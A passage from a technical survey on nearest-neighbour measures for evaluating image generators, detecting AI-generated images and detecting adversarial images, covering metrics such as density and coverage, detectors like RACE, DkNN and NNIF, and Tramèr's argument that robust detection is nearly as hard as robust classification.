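Average distance explains the differences between datasets less well. Fashion-MNIST images were slightly farther from their training data than MNIST images (0.42 compared with 0.40, after rescaling), yet the attack succeeded on only 6.4% of them, compared with 9.7% for MNIST. For CIFAR-10, the distance was 0.67 and the success rate 37.9%. The permitted pixel change also differed between the three datasets, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

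Zhang and colleagues then made MNIST images more vulnerable to attack by reducing their contrast to 70%. The digits remained easy to read, and the network's accuracy on them was 98.4%. However, the attack's success rate rose from 9.7% to 98.6%, or to 82.5% when the permitted pixel change was reduced in line with the contrast. The distances to the nearest training images barely changed, so the researchers could not use them to detect the altered images reliably.

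## Generated images measured against real neighbours

The generated images in the 2020 histogram came from Song and Ermon's 2019 model, which is now a weak generator. Its Fréchet inception distance (FID) on CIFAR-10 was 25.3. FID compares the mean and spread of real and generated embeddings, and a lower value means a closer match. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras et al., 2022) reports an FID of 1.97 for a diffusion model. No NNK neighbour counts appear to exist for these newer generators. Other measures compare their images with real neighbours, but the results are mixed on whether generated images still have sparser support.

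### Three collections of real images

A generated image can have neighbours in three collections, which are easy to confuse:

- The generator's training set contains the images from which the generator learned.
- The classifier's training set supplies the candidates for NNK.
- A reference bank is a set of real images that somebody has collected for comparison.

In the 2020 experiment, the generator and the classifier both trained on CIFAR-10. Today they usually train on different data. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, learned from a huge collection of captioned web pictures. It could generate a truck that nearly copies one of those pictures but is far from every truck in CIFAR-10. Whether an image has few training neighbours therefore depends on whether they are counted in the classifier's training set or the generator's.

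### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Researchers who build generators have their own neighbour measures. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues draw a ball around the embedding of each real image, just large enough to reach its kth nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that lie in at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that lie in at least one ball drawn around a generated image, where each ball reaches that image's kth nearest generated neighbour.

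Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, use only the balls around real images, because a single stray generated image can have an enormous ball. Suppose there are N real images and M generated ones, y₁ to y_M, and call the ball around the ith real image B_i. The three measures that use these balls are:

- precision = (number of y_j that lie in at least one B_i) / M
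- density = (1/kM) Σ_j (number of balls B_i that contain y_j)
- coverage = (number of balls B_i that contain at least one y_j) / N

For example, five real images lie on a line at 0, 1, 3, 4 and 10, with k = 1. Each of the first four is 1 away from its nearest real neighbour, and the last is 6 away. These distances are the radii of the balls around the images, so the balls are the intervals from −1 to 1, 0 to 2, 2 to 4, 3 to 5, and 4 to 16. A generator produces four images, at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 7.

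| | Generated at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | The same, plus one at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 3/3 = 1 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Recall | 0/5 = 0 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Density | (2 + 2 + 2)/3 = 2 | (2 + 2 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1.75 |
| Coverage | 2/5 = 0.4 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

Each of the first three images lies in the balls around 0 and 1. The generated image at 7 is 3 away from the nearest real image, but it counts towards precision because it lies in the large ball around the isolated real image at 10. The generated image's own ball has a radius of 6.4 and contains four of the five real images, which raises recall from 0 to 0.8. Coverage rises by only one ball.

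For new images from the same source as the real ones, density averages exactly 1. Suppose we rank the distances from any real image to the N − 1 other real images and the new image. The new image is equally likely to have any of the N ranks, so it is among the k nearest with probability k/N. It therefore lies in k of the N balls on average, and dividing by k gives 1. Precision has no such fixed reference value, so it must be compared with the precision of real images that weren't used to draw the balls.

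### Scores of recent generators

Published tables for ImageNet generators usually include precision and recall but rarely density. The values below are for 256×256-pixel images. Peebles and Xie's *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2023) reports the values for DiT and BigGAN-deep, a 2019 model. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports those for VAR and for real validation images, and *Representation Alignment for Generation* (Yu, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) reports those for REPA.

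| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Real validation images | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| BigGAN-deep | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| DiT without guidance | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| DiT with guidance | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| VAR, largest model | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| REPA | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Guidance is an adjustable setting for sampling from a diffusion model. At each step, the model makes one prediction for the requested class and one without a class, and guidance exaggerates the difference between them. This makes the images more typical of their class and less varied.

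Without guidance, DiT's images fall inside the balls around real images less often than real validation images do, but guidance raises their rate above that of the validation images. Whether the same network's images are better or worse supported than real ones on this measure therefore depends on a sampling setting. Small differences between papers may reflect their test procedures, but both DiT rows come from the same paper.

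These results are evidence against a general rule that generated images have fewer training neighbours than real ones. The 2020 observation may still hold for its own generator, which used no guidance and matched the training data much less closely.

### What a density above 1 would mean

If generated images fall where real images are scarce, they should lie in fewer balls, so their density should be below 1. A density above 1 means they lie in more balls than new real images do, which is evidence that real images are not scarce around them in that embedding.

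A high density would not rule out a low NNK count. In the example on the line, NNK with a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1 selects two neighbours for each of the generated images at 0.5 and 7, although the image at 0.5 lies in two balls and the one at 7 lies in only one. Near-duplicate photographs also raise the density of an image near them but may add nothing to its NNK count.

A high density is also weaker evidence of crowding than the name suggests, because the balls are larger where real images are sparse. If there were so many real images that their spacing hardly changed across a ball, every position well inside the data would lie in k balls on average, whether or not the region was crowded. A generator that drew only the most typical images would then have a density of 1, the same as a perfect generator.

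In many dimensions, an image can lie in thousands of balls because it is near the centre of the data, where there may be no real images. Suppose that 10,000 real images lie in random directions from the origin in 2,048 dimensions, all at distance 1, and 10,000 generated images lie in random directions at distance 0.8. Any two real images are about 1.41 apart, and with k = 5 the balls around them have a radius of about 1.36. A typical generated image is √(1 + 0.64) = 1.28 from a typical real one, so nearly every generated image lies inside nearly every ball. Precision is 1 and density is close to 10,000/5 = 2,000. Recall is 0, because the balls around the generated images have a radius of about 1.09, which is too small to reach the real images.

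Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023) analyse this effect in *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity of Generative Models in High Dimensions*. Real embeddings are less evenly arranged than the points in this example, so the effect should be smaller for them. But a generator whose images are slightly too average could still get a density above 1 without reproducing the crowded parts of the data.

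*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment of diffusion models* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) found that the usual embedding, from an ImageNet classifier called Inception, matches human judgements of realism poorly. It recommends DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) ran existing measures through simple checks with known answers and concluded that all of them are flawed.

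### The preference for typical images

Brokman, Giloni and colleagues (2025), in *Manifold Induced Biases for Zero-shot and Few-shot Detection of Generated Images*, detect generated images using the probability that a diffusion model implicitly assigns to each possible image. They argue that generated images end up near local peaks in the logarithm of this probability, whereas real photographs can be anywhere.

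A diffusion model cannot report the height of the landscape directly, but its noise predictions indicate which way is uphill. The detector uses them as follows:

1. Add 64 random disturbances of equal size to the image, which places 64 points on a sphere around it.
2. Ask Stable Diffusion 1.4 to predict the noise at each point.
3. Check whether the uphill directions point back towards the image, as they would around a peak, and how steep the slopes are.
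4. Combine these results, plus a term for the model's bias towards the image, into one score.

The detector needs no generated examples, and 1,000 real images are enough to set its threshold. On about 200,000 images, half of them from 20 generators, it had an average AUROC of 0.835 and classified 74% of images correctly. JPEG compression lowered AUROC by 3.45%, and mild blurring by 1.2%.

The theory behind the score is less well supported than the result. A diffusion model that samples correctly draws images in proportion to their probability density, but in many dimensions these samples don't fall at the distribution's peaks. For a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the peak is at the centre, but nearly all samples are about 55 units away. The argument therefore depends on the learned distribution having many small peaks that the true one lacks. Brokman and colleagues assume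 this and illustrate it with a two-dimensional model of three clusters. Their derivation concerns the images themselves, but they calculate the final score from embeddings produced by CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They say that no full theory explains why Stable Diffusion's learned distribution helps to detect images from unrelated generators.

Yang and Liu (2026), in *GLID*, scored face images by the error in Stable Diffusion's noise predictions, assuming that generated images would have larger errors. On images from text-to-image models, the AUROC was 0.102, meaning that a generated image had a smaller error than a real one in about 90% of pairs. Yang and Liu infer that these generated images are close to the generator's own manifold.

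Both results are about support from a generator's learned distribution. An image can be at a peak of that distribution and still have few neighbours in a CIFAR-10 classifier's training set, particularly if the learned distribution has a peak where there are few real images.

### Near-copies of training images

Generators sometimes reproduce an image from their training set. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues recovered 1,280 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images from diffusion models trained on that dataset. They also recovered about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion, after generating 175 million images from the captions of heavily duplicated training images.

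An exact copy has an NNK count of 1, so copying could have lowered the 2019 generator's average count. However, about 16% of the generated images would have to be exact copies to lower an average of 20 to 17. Stable Diffusion's copying rate was far below 1%, even with captions chosen to provoke copying. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The ball measures cannot distinguish a copy from a good new image. A generator that returned its training images at random would have excellent precision, recall, density and coverage when tested against that training set. Stein and colleagues found evidence of memorisation on CIFAR-10 but not necessarily on larger datasets such as ImageNet. None of the measures they tested could distinguish memorisation from other faults, such as a lack of variety.

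### Comparing real and generated banks

Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, detect generated images by comparing them with two banks, one of real images and one of images from ProGAN. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of generator trained against a second network that learns to spot its output. The detector finds the test image's nearest neighbour in each bank, using cosine distance between CLIP embeddings, and gives the image the label of the closer one.

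Ojha and colleagues designed the method to avoid a failure in detectors trained on one generator. A network trained to separate real images from ProGAN's learns to detect the traces ProGAN leaves, then labels everything without them as real, including images from diffusion models. CLIP was not trained to make this distinction, so its embedding gives no special importance to ProGAN's traces. On unseen diffusion and autoregressive generators, Ojha and colleagues report accuracy 25.9 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method.

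The detector only compares an image's distances to its nearest real and generated neighbours, so it doesn't test for sparse support. A photograph of an unusual object might be 0.50 from its nearest real neighbour and 0.55 from its nearest generated one. The detector would correctly classify it as real, although it is isolated in both banks. A generated picture of a common object might be 0.12 from a real neighbour and 0.10 from a generated one. The detector would flag it, although it is well supported by real images.

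Later tests of CLIP-based detectors of this kind show how much the training examples matter. *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Mu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) retrained Ojha and colleagues' detector on images from GenImage, a benchmark with several generators, and got an average AUROC of 92.5% over six benchmarks. Yang and Liu trained a simple classifier on the same kind of embedding, using faces swapped or altered in real videos. It reached only 0.606 on entirely generated faces.

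### A bank of real images only

Measuring distance from real images alone is a more direct test of sparse support. Mu and colleagues' own detector, RACE, uses 5,000 reference photographs from three collections (ImageNet, LSUN and MS COCO) and trains its added parts only on real images. It combines three measurements:

- the mean cosine distance to the 16 nearest reference photographs, in an embedding built from DINOv2 and CLIP;
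- the movement of the DINOv2 embedding when the detector adds faint noise to the image;
- the error with which a network trained on real photographs reconstructs fine noise traces in three small patches.

RACE had the highest average AUROC of the 14 detectors compared, at 96.6%, across the six benchmarks, which included recent commercial generators such as GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. Mu and colleagues also removed RACE's parts one at a time and reported the results as average precision (AP), which summarises how many of the flagged images are generated as the threshold loosens. AP is unrelated to the ball measure called precision.

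| Measurements used | Mean AP |
|---|---|
| Noise traces | 89.3% |
| Noise traces and neighbour distance | 89.8% |
| Neighbour distance and sensitivity to noise | 80.0% |
| All three | 95.4% |

Adding neighbour distance to the noise traces raised the average score by only half a percentage point, and it slightly lowered the score on one benchmark. Then adding sensitivity to noise raised the average by almost six points. Mu and colleagues did not test the full detector without neighbour distance, so neighbour distance may contribute more in combination with sensitivity. Even so, most of RACE's success seems to come from properties other than distance from real images.

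The choice of real photographs also affects the result. With the same generated images from GenImage, RACE had these scores on real photographs from four sources:

| Real test photographs | AUROC | Real photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| MS COCO | 97.1% | 4.0% |
| ImageNet | 93.6% | 7.9% |
| Open Images, absent from the bank | 90.6% | 9.1% |

Mu and colleagues set the threshold on a mixture of the first three collections so that it would flag 5% of real images. The three rates average 4.7% but differ by a factor of more than three. LSUN photographs show a limited range of scenes and objects, which may give them closer neighbours in the bank. A claim that generated images are farther from real neighbours than real images are therefore needs to specify which real images were compared. The reference bank also complicates the comparison because part of it comes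 from ImageNet, the collection used to train several GenImage generators, including BigGAN.

### multiLID on diffusion images

*Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023), which applied multiLID to generated images, reported the best scores of any neighbour-based detector. The method used ten neighbours at each of eight layers of the untrained network, which gave 80 features per image. A random forest trained on these features had perfect accuracy, to two decimal places, on test images for all seven diffusion models tested on bedroom pictures. About 800 generated training images were enough to reach this accuracy.

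These scores apply only when the detector has trained on images from the generator being tested. Accuracy was very low when the detector was trained on images from one diffusion model and tested on images from another. If all generated images shared one neighbour pattern, such as unusually sparse support, the detector should have transferred better. It seems to have learned a separate pattern for each model. A trained network gave no better results than an untrained one, which suggests that the patterns involve fine texture more than the objects shown.

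The detector also handled compressed or blurred test images only when its training data included such images. Mahara and Rishe (2025), in *Methods and Trends in Detecting Generated Images*, describe it as resilient to both and suitable for real use, but don't mention this condition. Yang and Liu list the paper as retracted by its authors and give no reason, though it is still in the proceedings of a 2023 computer-vision workshop. The perfect scores deserve little weight until independent researchers repeat the experiment.

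### Detectors that use no neighbour bank

Several recent methods measure how an image's embedding responds to a small change, assuming that networks trained on real images are more stable on them. RIGID, an early example, adds noise to the image and compares the embeddings before and after. *Intermediate Representations Are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) blurs the image instead and compares CLIP embeddings at layer 13, an intermediate layer chosen using labelled images from GenImage. The AUROC was 0.930 on GenImage, ranging from 0.80 to 0.999 across individual generators. With the same layer, it was 0.891 on Forensics Small, a collection of images from 4,803 generator models.

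Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions*, explain this kind of test geometrically. They say a harmless transformation moves a real image along the surface of natural images, where a well-trained network's output hardly changes. A generated image lies off the surface, so the output changes more. Based on two-dimensional plots of DINOv2 embeddings, they also write that images from newer generators lie closer to the surface. Such plots distort distances, so they illustrate the trend but don't measure it. Zhang and colleagues' detector, ConV, had an average AUROC of 72.5% in Mu and colleagues' tests.

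The assumption that generated images are less stable than real ones does not hold for every generator. RIGID had an AUROC of 0.813 in Huang and colleagues' tests on GenImage, but 0.439 across Brokman and colleagues' 20 generators. A version of RIGID that blurs faces had an AUROC of 0.043 in Yang and Liu's tests on images from text-to-image models. Reversing the rule would have given 0.957, so those generated images were almost always more stable than the real ones. Without knowing the generator, a user cannot tell which way to apply the rule.

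Yang and Liu's own method, GLID, uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) but no training neighbours. It splits a single face image into 256 patches, computes an embedding for each, and applies the LID formula to the distances between the patches. The result describes how parts of the image relate to each other, so it is not evidence about how many real images are nearby.

LID alone detected entirely generated faces with an AUROC of 0.791, but over all 16 test sets, most of which contained swapped or re-animated faces, it reached only 0.548. Images from GANs stood out most at the network's last layer, while images from diffusion models stood out most in the middle, where the AUROC was 0.892, compared with 0.581 at the last layer. A low score from one layer may therefore mean only that it was the wrong layer for that generator.

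GLID adds LID to an ordinary trained detector and gives LID more influence when the detector's prediction is uncertain. This raised the AUROC on generated faces from 0.731 to 0.816 and the average over all test sets from 0.798 to 0.805.

Compression affects some methods much more than others. On images from autoregressive generators, JPEG compression at quality 50 reduced RACE's average precision from 92.8% to about 90%, while that of IAPL, a detector trained on generated images, fell from nearly 100% to about 67%. The same compression reduced the AUROC of GLID's LID score on text-to-image faces from 0.822 to 0.783.

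Training a detector on examples from a new generator can make such geometric measures unnecessary. When Yang and Liu added 113 entirely generated faces, 1% of the total, to the ordinary detector's training images, the detector's AUROC on generated faces rose from 0.720 to 0.873. Adding LID improved the original detector's AUROC by 0.100 but did not improve the retrained detector's.

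## Neighbour-based detectors as a defence against adversarial images

To use a neighbour measure as a defence, someone has to decide which values are suspicious and what to do with the images that have them. Usually the detector rejects these images, and the system either gives them no label or passes them to a person.

### From a score to a decision

Setting up a neighbour-based detector takes four steps.

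1. Choose the layer or layers in which to look for neighbours, and a reference set, which is usually the classifier's training set.
2. Choose a score, such as the mean distance to the k nearest reference images.
3. Compute the score for real images that are in neither the training set nor the reference set, and set a threshold that only a small share of them exceed.
4. Reject every new image with a score above the threshold, and let the classifier label the rest.

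Step 3 needs held-out images because a reference image is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest, where n is the number of held-out scores and α is the permitted false-alarm rate. With 999 held-out images and an α of 5%, that is the 950th lowest score. A new real image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The top 50 places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

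The rule controls only false alarms, so it works for any score, even one that can't distinguish attacked images from clean ones. The detection rate depends on the attack and has to be measured separately on attacked images.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, check a network's label against the labels of nearby training images at every layer. Their method, DkNN, leaves the trained network unchanged. At each layer, it finds the k training images whose outputs are most similar to the test image's by cosine similarity, with k = 75 in their experiments. The nonconformity of a possible label j is the number of these neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label:

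α(x, j) = Σ over layers (number of neighbours whose label is not j).

DkNN then compares α(x, j) with the nonconformity of held-out real images, called the calibration set, each computed using the image's true label. The p-value of label j is the share of calibration images whose nonconformity is at least α(x, j). DkNN predicts the label with the largest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's credibility, and 1 minus the second-largest p-value is its confidence.

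Suppose the network has four layers, so a test image has 300 neighbours. If 240 of them are 7s, 50 are 1s and 10 are other digits, the nonconformity is 60 for the label 7 and 250 for the label 1. If 30 of 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of 60 or more, and none reaches 250, the p-value is 4% for the 7 and 0% for the 1. DkNN therefore labels the image a 7. Its confidence is 100% because every other digit has a p-value of 0%, but its credibility is only 4% because the 7 has less support than 96% of the calibration images have for their own labels.

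Credibility measures agreement between the neighbours' labels, so it does not directly depend on distance or on the NNK neighbour count. An image far from all the training data has a credibility of 100% if all 300 of its neighbours are 7s.

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on MNIST, SVHN and German traffic signs (GTSRB), calibrating it on 750 to 850 images per dataset, none of them attacked. On unaltered images, its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the plain network's. The table lists accuracy on attacked images, first for the plain network and then for DkNN. The attacks were designed against the network, without accounting for DkNN.

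| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 27.1%, 54.9% | 9.3%, 28.6% | 12.3%, 22.3% |
| Iterative | 0.7%, 16.8% | 4.7%, 17.9% | 6.5%, 13.6% |
| Optimisation-based (Carlini and Wagner) | 0.7%, 94.4% | 4.7%, 80.5% | 3.0%, 74.5% |

DkNN recovers the correct label for some attacked images because their neighbours in the early layers still tend to belong to the original class. It corrected most images from the optimisation-based attack but few from the iterative attack, probably because the optimisation-based attack left the fewest neighbours that agreed with the network's wrong label.

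On traffic signs, most attacked images had a credibility below 50%. Rejecting every image below 50% would be far too strict, because it could also reject up to about half of all real images. If a test image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the p-value of its true label is below 5% about 5% of the time and below 50% about half the time. The credibility is never lower than that p-value. A defender who wants at most 5% false alarms must therefore set the threshold at about 5%, and many of the attacked images may be above it.

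### Influential images, graphs and altered copies

*Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) describes a detector that checks whether the training images closest to a test image are also those that most influenced its label. An influence function estimates how much the network's error on the test image would change if training had given one training image slightly more weight. A training image is helpful if the extra weight would reduce the error. The most helpful images for a normal photograph tend to be among its nearest neighbours in the embedding, while those for an adversarial image tend to be farther away.

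Cohen and colleagues' detector, NNIF, records the distances and neighbour ranks of the most helpful and most harmful training images. A logistic regression trained on normal and attacked images then combines these values. For comparison, they also trained a detector on DkNN's p-values. This version needs attacked images for training, which may be why Yun and colleagues list DkNN as requiring them, although the original DkNN does not.

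The table shows the detectors' AUROC against attackers who did not know about them. Here, NNIF and the Mahalanobis detector, which uses Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, used all the network's layers. DkNN used only the embedding because it worked poorly with all the layers.

| Images and attack | DkNN, trained version | Mahalanobis | NNIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient method | 87.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
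| CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent | 86.8% | 94.7% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10, EAD | 85.2% | 89.4% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DeepFool | 76.7% | 62.1% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-100, projected gradient descent | 73.8% | 78.5% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100, EAD | 78.4% | 62.9% | 74.9% |

NNIF did best on most attacks, and LID came last of the four methods on every CIFAR-100 attack. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, which may make neighbours less informative.

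Most of NNIF's success comes from one feature, the distance to the most helpful training images. For DeepFool attacks on CIFAR-10, this feature alone had an AUROC of 99.79%, compared with 99.82% for all four features together. NNIF is therefore close to an ordinary distance measure with a better choice of reference images.

That choice takes a lot of computation, because the detector has to estimate the influence of the training images for every new test image. In their tests, Cohen and colleagues used only 10,000 of their 49,000 training images for this step, and they say the method needs to be much faster for real-time use.

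The detector's performance also depends on which attacks it has trained on. When NNIF was trained using only the embedding layer and only fast gradient attacks, its AUROC on five other attacks ranged from 87% to 99% on CIFAR-10 and from 70% to 93% on CIFAR-100.

A graph can add information about how the neighbours relate to each other. *MARGIN* (2017) links each image, normal or attacked, to its neighbours in the embedding. Scores that used these links separated attacked from normal images much better than the underlying statistical scores, including kernel density. But the graph contained attacked images, and a defender may not have examples of the attack in question.

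In *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (2022), the neighbours are altered copies of the test image, such as crops, rather than training images. A second network, trained without labels, compares the image with its copies. This avoids storing and searching a reference set, but in a comparison by Yun and colleagues, the second network had 11.91 times as many parameters as the classifier it protected.

### NNK measures as scores

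An NNK detector could use the neighbour count, the sum of the raw weights or the reconstruction error as its score. The defender would run NNK on held-out real images, with the same layer, kernel and k as for the test images, and set the threshold from their scores.

- A low count would be suspicious. Because the count is a whole number, the defender could choose from only a few thresholds. If 3% of the held-out images had at most nine neighbours and 8% had at most ten, no threshold would give a false-alarm rate of 5%.
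- A low sum of raw weights would be suspicious with the Gaussian kernel, but with the cosine kernel the sum can miss a move away from the data.
- A high error would be suspicious, whether the image lies off the data's surface or past its edge.

All three scores ignore labels, so an attacked truck image that ends up in the middle of the frog images could pass all of them. DkNN could detect it only if its neighbours in earlier layers were still trucks. A defender could combine the two ideas by replacing DkNN's count of disagreeing neighbours with the total NNK weight of those neighbours.

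Shekkizhar and Ortega set no threshold for their counts, and Gulati and colleagues tested the error only on unaltered texts, so neither result gives a detection rate for adversarial images.

### False alarms

Suppose a detector catches 95% of adversarial images and wrongly flags 5% of real ones, and one image in 1,000 is adversarial. In a million images, the detector catches 950 of the 1,000 adversarial ones and wrongly flags 49,950 of the 999,000 real ones. Only about 2% of the 50,900 flagged images are adversarial.

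This problem usually doesn't show up in experiments because they use similar numbers of real and attacked images. Cohen and colleagues, for example, made an attacked copy of every test image that the network classified correctly. If half the test images are adversarial, 95% of the images the same detector flags would be adversarial. AUROC doesn't show the problem either, because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

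If the false-alarm rate were 0.1% and the detector still caught 95% of attacks, about half of the flagged images would be adversarial. But a stricter threshold would usually catch fewer attacks, and one this strict requires more calibration data than the 750 images Papernot and McDaniel used. With 750 images, the rule from Yun and colleagues sets the threshold at the score ranked 751 × 0.999, which rounds up to 751, but there are only 750 scores. The rule needs at least 999 images, and with exactly that many the threshold is the highest score, so it depends on a single photograph that may be unusual.

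### Rare but genuine images

A false-alarm rate of 5% is an average over all real images, and the rate can be much higher for some of them. If 2% of real images are unusual and the detector flags half of these, it can flag 4.1% of the others and still average 5%.

DkNN can give genuine images low credibility, which puts them at risk of rejection. When Papernot and McDaniel rotated test images by 45 degrees, average credibility was 9% for MNIST digits and 18% for SVHN house numbers. Images with no correct label had similar averages, 6% for letters shown to the MNIST network and 15% for CIFAR-10 photographs shown to the SVHN network. A digit classifier should reject a letter, but a rotated 4 still has a correct label. Rejecting the rotated digit may be better than mislabelling it, since the network had not learned to handle such rotations, but it would be a mistake to treat the person who sent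 it as an attacker.

The source of the photographs also matters, as RACE's uneven false-alarm rates on different collections showed.

Papernot and McDaniel examined the training neighbours of a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a widely used ImageNet classifier labelled "basketball". The ten nearest training images with that label showed seven black and three white players, often with a ball in the air. When they cropped the ball out, the label changed to "racket", and all ten neighbours showed white tennis players, mostly on grass. Papernot and McDaniel conclude that the ball contributed to the first label in addition to skin colour. The example shows that neighbours reflect who appears in the training set and in what setting, so a detector that relies on them could flag some groups of people more often than others. Measuring this would require false-alarm rates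 for each group, and Papernot and McDaniel did not examine rejection rates for photographs of people.

A separate threshold for each group would even out the rates if the defender knew which group each image belonged to. For a 5% rate, the rule needs at least 19 held-out images per group, and many more for a stable threshold. These images are hardest to find for the rarest groups.

### Why robust detection is hard

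Attackers who know how a detector works can try to design images that evade it. Papernot and McDaniel tested their method against such adaptive attacks and judged that it held up, as did Cohen and colleagues with theirs. But later evaluations by other researchers completely broke many published detectors.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to expect such failures. It is a proof that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier, which researchers have found very hard to do. The proof treats a detector as a classifier that can also reject images. The detector is robust on an image up to a distance ε if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or labels it correctly. The following procedure turns it into a classifier that is robust up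 to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all images within ε/2 of the input for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a truck by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered picture, the label is "truck", as it is for every image the detector accepts within ε of the original. If the detector rejects the altered picture, the search will find an accepted image, because the original lies within ε/2. Whichever image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector labels that image "truck" too.

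The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust up to ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust up to ε if it rejects every input within ε/2 of an image it labels differently. This detector also rejects real images near a class boundary, so its accuracy on unaltered images can fall as low as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

The search in step 2 would take far too long with a neural network, so the resulting classifier is not practical. Tramèr uses the procedure to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. It needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Adversarial training reaches 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, but not on new ones. A claim of robust detection up to ε should therefore be as surprising as a claim of robust classification up to ε/2.

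Detection rates can be converted into such a claim because a detector's error rate under attack is at most the sum of its false-alarm rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate. The detector in the false-alarm example has 5% false alarms and 5% misses. With a CIFAR-10 classifier that has a 2.7% error rate, like Shekkizhar and Ortega's, the sum is 12.7%. If those rates held for every attack that changes pixels by up to 8/255, they would imply a classifier with 87.3% accuracy against changes of up to 4/255. The best such classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached about 79%.

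Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the results implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. Three of the 12 use measures from earlier sections:

| Detector based on | Images | Largest change, ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 (Euclidean distance) | at least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density and dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (Euclidean distance) | at least 43% | 36% |
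| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel value | at least 81% | 59% |

Applying the test means treating results on a few fixed attacks as claims about every possible attack, which is more than most developers measured. The test therefore shows only that the reported numbers probably would not hold against the strongest attack, not that they are wrong. A detector could in principle be a breakthrough, but one based on simple statistics of a network's features is unlikely to be.

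Results for defences with proven guarantees closely match the theory. One classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 4/255, and one detector had 37% against changes twice as large. The reduction covers only attacks of limited size and does not apply to generated images, because they have no nearby original to recover.

### When nearest-neighbour rules are robust

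Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, study how far an attacker must move an input to change the majority label among its k nearest training points when there are two classes. If k stays fixed while the training set grows, that distance shrinks to zero wherever both labels have some chance of occurring. More data puts more separate groups of k training points within the attacker's reach, and eventually the wrong label has a majority in one of them. If 10% of labels are wrong, the wrong label has a majority in about 2.8% of groups of three. The result extends Belkin and colleagues' argument about single mislabelled points to majorities in small groups.

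Larger values of k average out the noise. Wang and colleagues prove that the rule becomes as robust as the Bayes classifier if k grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), for n training points in d dimensions. With 50,000 images and a 640-entry embedding, this is about 18,600, ignoring a constant factor. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, so most of the 18,600 neighbours would have the wrong label. Wang and colleagues agree that such a k is too large to be practical, and leave open whether the rule needs it.

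Their alternative still uses only the single nearest neighbour (k = 1), but first removes training points that lie close to points with a different label. On three datasets, this pruned rule withstood several standard attacks about as well as or better than both the ordinary nearest-neighbour rule and one with adversarial training.

Noise-free, well-separated classes are much easier to defend. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) considers classes that are always more than 2r apart. With enough data, even the single nearest neighbour then gives the right label for almost every input, and still does when an attacker moves the input by less than r.

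Even when classes are well separated, robustness depends on the classification method. In one example, the first class occupies the interval from 0 to 0.25 and the second the interval from 0.5 to 1. A histogram classifier divides the line into cells and uses the majority label in each. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 contains no training points, so the classifier assigns it to the second class by default. An attacker who can move an input by 0.1 can push anything between 0.15 and 0.25 into the wrong class. A nearest-neighbour classifier places the boundary close to 0.375, too far for this attacker to reach from either class.

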